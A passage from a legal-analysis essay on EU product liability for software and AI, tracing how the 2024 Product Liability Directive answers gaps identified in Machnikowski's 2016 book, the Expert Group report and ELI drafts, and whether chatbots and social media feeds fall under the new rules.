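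If the internet provider was at fault, she cannot claim against it under the Directive, which does not cover services. Liivak's solution is to ask whether the device should have coped with the failure. The public may expect a self-driving car to remain safe when a vital service fails, and by the same reasoning a detector should sound its own siren when it loses its connection.

BEUC would go further by making everyone involved in producing digital goods jointly liable if their work affected what users could reasonably expect, and by requiring the victim to prove only that a product had caused damage. Bauer and Sisto object that in complex software it can be impossible to say which company was at fault, so insurers cannot tell where the risk lies. But the victim faces the same uncertainty and has fewer means of resolving it than the companies, which at least have their own technical records.

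Sometimes an injured person has no producer in the EU to sue. Machnikowski's example is a phone charger, made outside the EU and bought on a global trading platform, that gives its user an electric shock. The platform stored and delivered the charger but did not make, import or sell it, so the victim has to sue a distant manufacturer, if she can identify it.

The ten-year limit runs separately for each device. If the smoke detector went into circulation in 2014 and the hub in 2021, then after a fire in 2025 the homeowner may have a claim over the hub but not the detector. Liivak defends the limit for cars because they age quickly and most design and manufacturing defects appear in the first few years. BEUC wants twenty years, which the European Parliament proposed in 1998 for hidden defects. It relies on *Howald Moor v Switzerland*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a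 ten-year limit had deprived an asbestos victim of access to a court. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so that case supports a longer period for slow-acting substances more clearly than for software. For updates, the starting date is a bigger problem than the length. If a manufacturer sends out a faulty update in the eleventh year, the owner's claim over the device has expired before the defect exists.

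## How the EU debate on AI liability used the book

The EU has rewritten its product liability law, and the new text deals with most of the difficulties Machnikowski described in 2016. This does not prove that his book had any influence, because lawyers and officials who had not read it could have noticed the same gaps. Better evidence comes from the works that cite the book and from the drafting Machnikowski took part in.

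### Who cites it

The most important citation is in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report that sixteen specialists in the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote at the European Commission's request. They explain that the drafters of the 1985 Directive were thinking of material objects that producers sell once and then no longer control. They then discuss the doubts this raises about software, self-learning systems and updates, and in footnote 81 refer readers to the last part of Machnikowski's Conclusions chapter on the Directive's "manifold difficulties".

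The footnote shows that the group knew Machnikowski's analysis and thought it worth reading. It is weaker evidence that the book changed anyone's mind, because Machnikowski was a member of the group and may have supplied the reference himself. The group also notes that the Commission acknowledged in 2018 that some of the Directive's key concepts no longer suited digital technology.

Other writers cite the book for the older law. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, uses its commentary for the long dispute that preceded the 1985 Directive, and cites the Conclusions chapter only as a different account of the Directive's origins. In Wagner's account, Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official in charge of the draft, took his main idea from the Californian judge Roger Traynor. Manufacturers would act as insurers, paying for accidents and recovering the cost from all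 their customers through higher prices. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the book as a survey of how national laws differ. None of these references concerns Machnikowski's analysis of new technologies.

### Machnikowski's part in the reform

Machnikowski's own work on the reform is easier to document. He was a member of the Expert Group, as was Bernhard Koch, who wrote the book's Austrian country report, which Nottage singled out for its treatment of new technologies.

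In findings 13 to 15, the Expert Group wanted producers to be strictly liable for defective digital products as well as tangible ones, because digital content now serves many of the purposes that physical goods served in 1985. A producer would also be liable for defects that arise after sale, as long as it controls the updates. This would cover the faulty update that switched off the burglar alarm, as well as a missing update that the producer had a duty to supply.

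Under finding 14, the development risk defence "should not apply", but the explanation that follows limits this to cases where "it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur". The maker of a household robot that learns from its surroundings would lose the defence, but a company whose product had a flaw that nobody had reason to suspect might keep it.

Under Finding 15, once a victim had shown that the technology caused the harm, the producer would have to prove that there was no defect if proving one would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim. Breaches of safety rules would have a similar effect. In the group's example, someone hacks a home Wi-Fi network in a way typical of poorly secured household devices, and the owner shows that her kettle did not meet a cybersecurity rule. The kettle's manufacturer then has to prove that the hacker got in through something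 else.

Bertolini and Episcopo doubt that such rules would help many people. A device may record everything it does, but the owner still needs an engineer to interpret the data. Proving that a product breaches a safety rule could cost about as much as certifying the product. A victim who no longer has to prove the defect may still have to prove that it caused the damage. They would consider presuming both the defect and the causal link, and letting the producer rebut them. Their argument is convincing for small claims, since few people would hire a software engineer over a ruined laptop.

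Bertolini and Episcopo also criticize the group's proposal to make operators strictly liable for technology that may typically cause significant harm, such as delivery robots in public places. The group would normally leave out smart-home devices, yet a faulty one can burn down a house with guests inside. Making operators liable as well as producers also gives the victim of a self-driving car crash more people to sue, and she may end up suing the weakest of them, the car's owner. Bertolini and Episcopo would prefer separate rules for each class of technology, each with one clearly responsible party. That would make claims simpler, but lawmakers would have to write new rules for every class that needed them, whereas a general product liability law applies to new devices as soon as they appear. Machnikowski's Introduction gives good reasons to doubt that lawmakers could keep up.

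According to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer told members of the European Parliament in January 2020 that the report was not the Commission's official position. In October that year, Parliament proposed strict liability for the operators of AI systems. Wagner reports that the Commission's justice and internal market departments disagreed about what to do, and that the Commission finally chose to update producers' liability instead. He thinks this was right because, as cars begin to drive themselves, control passes from the driver to the manufacturer, and liability should too.

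Meanwhile Machnikowski was working on the subject at the European Law Institute (ELI). The ELI published guiding principles for a reform in early 2021, answered the Commission's consultation on AI and civil liability in January 2022, and produced a complete draft directive that June. He and his co-authors on a later ELI paper had significant roles in most of these texts. One chapter of the draft directive went beyond defective products and proposed a common European liability for breaches of EU rules on product safety and market surveillance. This would have given victims a claim based on the breach itself, but the legislators did not adopt it.

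ELI says its work "visibly inspired and informed" both the Commission's proposal of September 2022 and the final law, though it is not the best judge of its own influence. It also says it shared much of that work informally with the EU institutions. Wagner thinks the rapid timetable left almost no room for academic input, although he names ELI's comments on the proposal as an exception. Both accounts could be right if ELI had most of its effect before the Commission published anything.

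### What the 2024 Directive changes

The European Parliament and Council adopted the 2024 Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, on 23 October 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 Directive covers only products marketed before that day, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

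Similarities between the new rules and Machnikowski's concerns are, on their own, weak evidence that the book influenced the rules, because Estonia already listed software as a product and BEUC had asked for liability for missing updates.

Article 4 now lists software as a product, and according to the preamble it makes no difference whether people download it, use it in the cloud or buy it inside a device. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that is not developed or supplied commercially. Under these rules, the woman whose new game destroyed her computer would have a claim. It no longer matters that she used the computer mainly to write research papers, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. The 500 ECU threshold has also gone. The Directive covers the loss or corruption of data, but not of data used for work, so she could not claim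 for the papers themselves.

Under Article 7, a court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. ELI concludes that if a robot becomes dangerous because its manufacturer designed it to learn, that ability may itself be the defect. The manufacturer cannot then argue that the robot was safe when it went on sale.

Article 11 keeps the development risk defence, against the Expert Group's advice. It refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The sensible reading is that a manufacturer that still controls a robot in its third year must keep up with the science until then, although its lawyers could use the word "or" to argue otherwise.

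Article 18 lets member states keep their existing exclusions of the defence. New exclusions must concern specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A government might meet these conditions for household robots, but "everything containing AI" seems too broad to be a specific category. Under the 1985 Directive, a government could have abolished the defence for all products, so states that kept it now have less freedom than before on the point where the Expert Group wanted to go furthest.

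A manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that its product was sound when it left the factory if the defect comes from something within its control, either an update or the lack of one needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. This helps the owner of the burglar alarm, as does Article 7, which requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. But the owner may still get no compensation for the stolen television, because Article 6 describes property damage in much the same words as before.

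A platform that stores and delivers a dangerous phone charger can now be liable under Article 8 as a "fulfilment service provider" if the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or authorised representative there. A cloud service that a product needs to perform one of its functions counts as a component, so a kettle manufacturer is also liable for defects in a service it chose to carry commands from the owner's phone.

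The 2024 Directive gives the homeowner who combined a smoke detector, a hub and a router from different companies less help than the Expert Group proposed. Under that proposal, companies cooperating on such a system would all be liable if the victim could show that one of its elements had caused the damage but not which. The Directive has no such rule, but it lets courts order companies to disclose evidence (Article 9). Courts must also presume a defect, or its link with the damage, if the victim faces excessive difficulties in proving it and shows that it is likely (Article 10). This is weaker than the reversal in finding 15, because the homeowner still has to show that a particular device was likely to be defective. However, the presumption can cover both defect and causation, which answers one of Bertolini and Episcopo's objections.

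The ten-year time limit on liability remains. Article 17 extends it to 25 years for personal injuries that take a long time to appear, such as those caused by asbestos. For software, the more relevant change is that a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. An ordinary security patch would probably not qualify, since the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, and also affect the risk. If a bad patch ruins a device in its eleventh year, the owner may have to argue that the patch is a separate product with its own ten-year period. That argument is reasonable now that software counts as a product.

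### The missing companion law and the late national ones

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims together with the new product liability rules. Wagner called the directive modest and saw no urgent need for it. It would have given victims better access to evidence and created presumptions about fault and causation, but no new right to compensation. The Commission officially withdrew the proposal in 2025.

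Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for legislation on AI liability after incidents in which AI agents caused concern, some of them during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The 2024 Directive already covers exploding chargers. Harm during testing makes a better case for a further law, because the Directive requires that a product has reached the market or entered service, and a system that its developer is still testing may not have done either.

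Most countries were slow to adopt national laws that put the 2024 Directive into effect. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), three had finished by late summer:

- Hungary, whose parliament adopted its law on 16 December 2025;
- Lithuania, on 25 June 2026;
- Croatia, on 7 July 2026.

The firm expected Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia to follow in the autumn, and knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. In Austria, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the 9 December deadline (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a time, except where judges can interpret those rules to fit the new ones.

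National differences are already appearing. Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Article 18 allows such choices. But Reed Smith also found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the Directive does not expressly let states change that threshold. Bertolini and Episcopo had warned in 2021 that vague rules on proof would cause national laws to diverge. Denmark wants to keep its own fault-based rules for distributors, so the Court of Justice may again have to decide how far the Directive lets Danish law differ.

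### Chatbots and social media

In June 2026, ELI published a paper on whether the new rules cover AI chatbots and social media. Its main authors are Koch, Machnikowski and Christiane Wendehorst, all former members of the Expert Group. None of the paper's 49 footnotes cites the 2016 book, so counting citations understates Machnikowski's part in the debate.

A wave of American lawsuits prompted the discussion. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the defective or negligent design of their platforms. In San Francisco, the parents of a boy who killed himself are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT played a part in his death. A European family would first have to show that such a system is a product, because the 2024 Directive covers software but not services as such.

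The simplest route is to treat the chatbot itself as software that its provider has put on the market. ELI distinguishes products from services by who primarily uses the software. In its analogy, someone who buys a defective car gets a product, while someone who takes a taxi gets a service, even if the cars are identical. For software, ELI asks who chose the program for the task, who decides when it runs, who enters the prompts or data, and who first checks the result. A person who talks to a companion chatbot does all of these things, so the chatbot is a product, whereas a tax adviser who puts a client's figures into a program provides a service.

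The test works well for chatbots but less well for a social media feed. The user decides when to open the app, but the platform decides what she sees, and she may enter no commands at all. ELI accepts that selecting posts may be part of a service, and proposes another route to liability based on the Court of Justice's 2001 decision in *Veedfald* (C-203/99). A Danish hospital had made a defective fluid, and another hospital under the same local authority used it to treat a patient. The Court held that the fluid had been in circulation even though nobody had marketed it. By analogy, a platform that writes its own selection algorithm could be liable as the algorithm's manufacturer. If it had bought the algorithm from another company, the victim would have to sue that company.

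Extending *Veedfald* this far is difficult because a fluid exists apart from the operation in which doctors use it, whereas choosing posts is much of what a social media platform does. ELI concedes that the Court might refuse to do so. Its remaining suggestion is to treat the platform as a related service, and therefore a component, of the app on the user's phone, which is clearly a product. This fits the wording of Article 4 but makes the platform an accessory of its own app, and ELI itself wonders whether the idea is too far-fetched.

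Bad information alone is not enough for liability on any of these routes. In *Krone*, the Court refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. ELI gives the example of a user's post that recommends leaving a horseradish poultice on the skin for eight hours instead of eight minutes. A platform that only displays the post is in the same position as the newspaper. If the platform's AI writes the recipe, or faulty training makes it select the one dangerous version among many correct ones, the software has caused the injury and the platform may be liable.

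The victim must also have suffered a kind of damage that the Directive covers. Article 6 includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so depression may qualify but ordinary anxiety does not. Money lost through bad investment software does not count, nor does discrimination as such. The connected kettle that reveals to strangers when its owner is away still causes no recoverable loss, because the Directive covers the destruction or corruption of private data but not its disclosure.

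Causation may be the hardest part. A chatbot usually does harm through what a person decides to do after using it, and other causes, such as bullying at school, may have contributed. The presumptions in Article 10 can help link a defect to the damage, but the producer may rebut them. National law determines whether the producer is liable when the victim's own act came in between or when there were several causes. Two families with the same evidence about the same chatbot could therefore get different outcomes in different member states.
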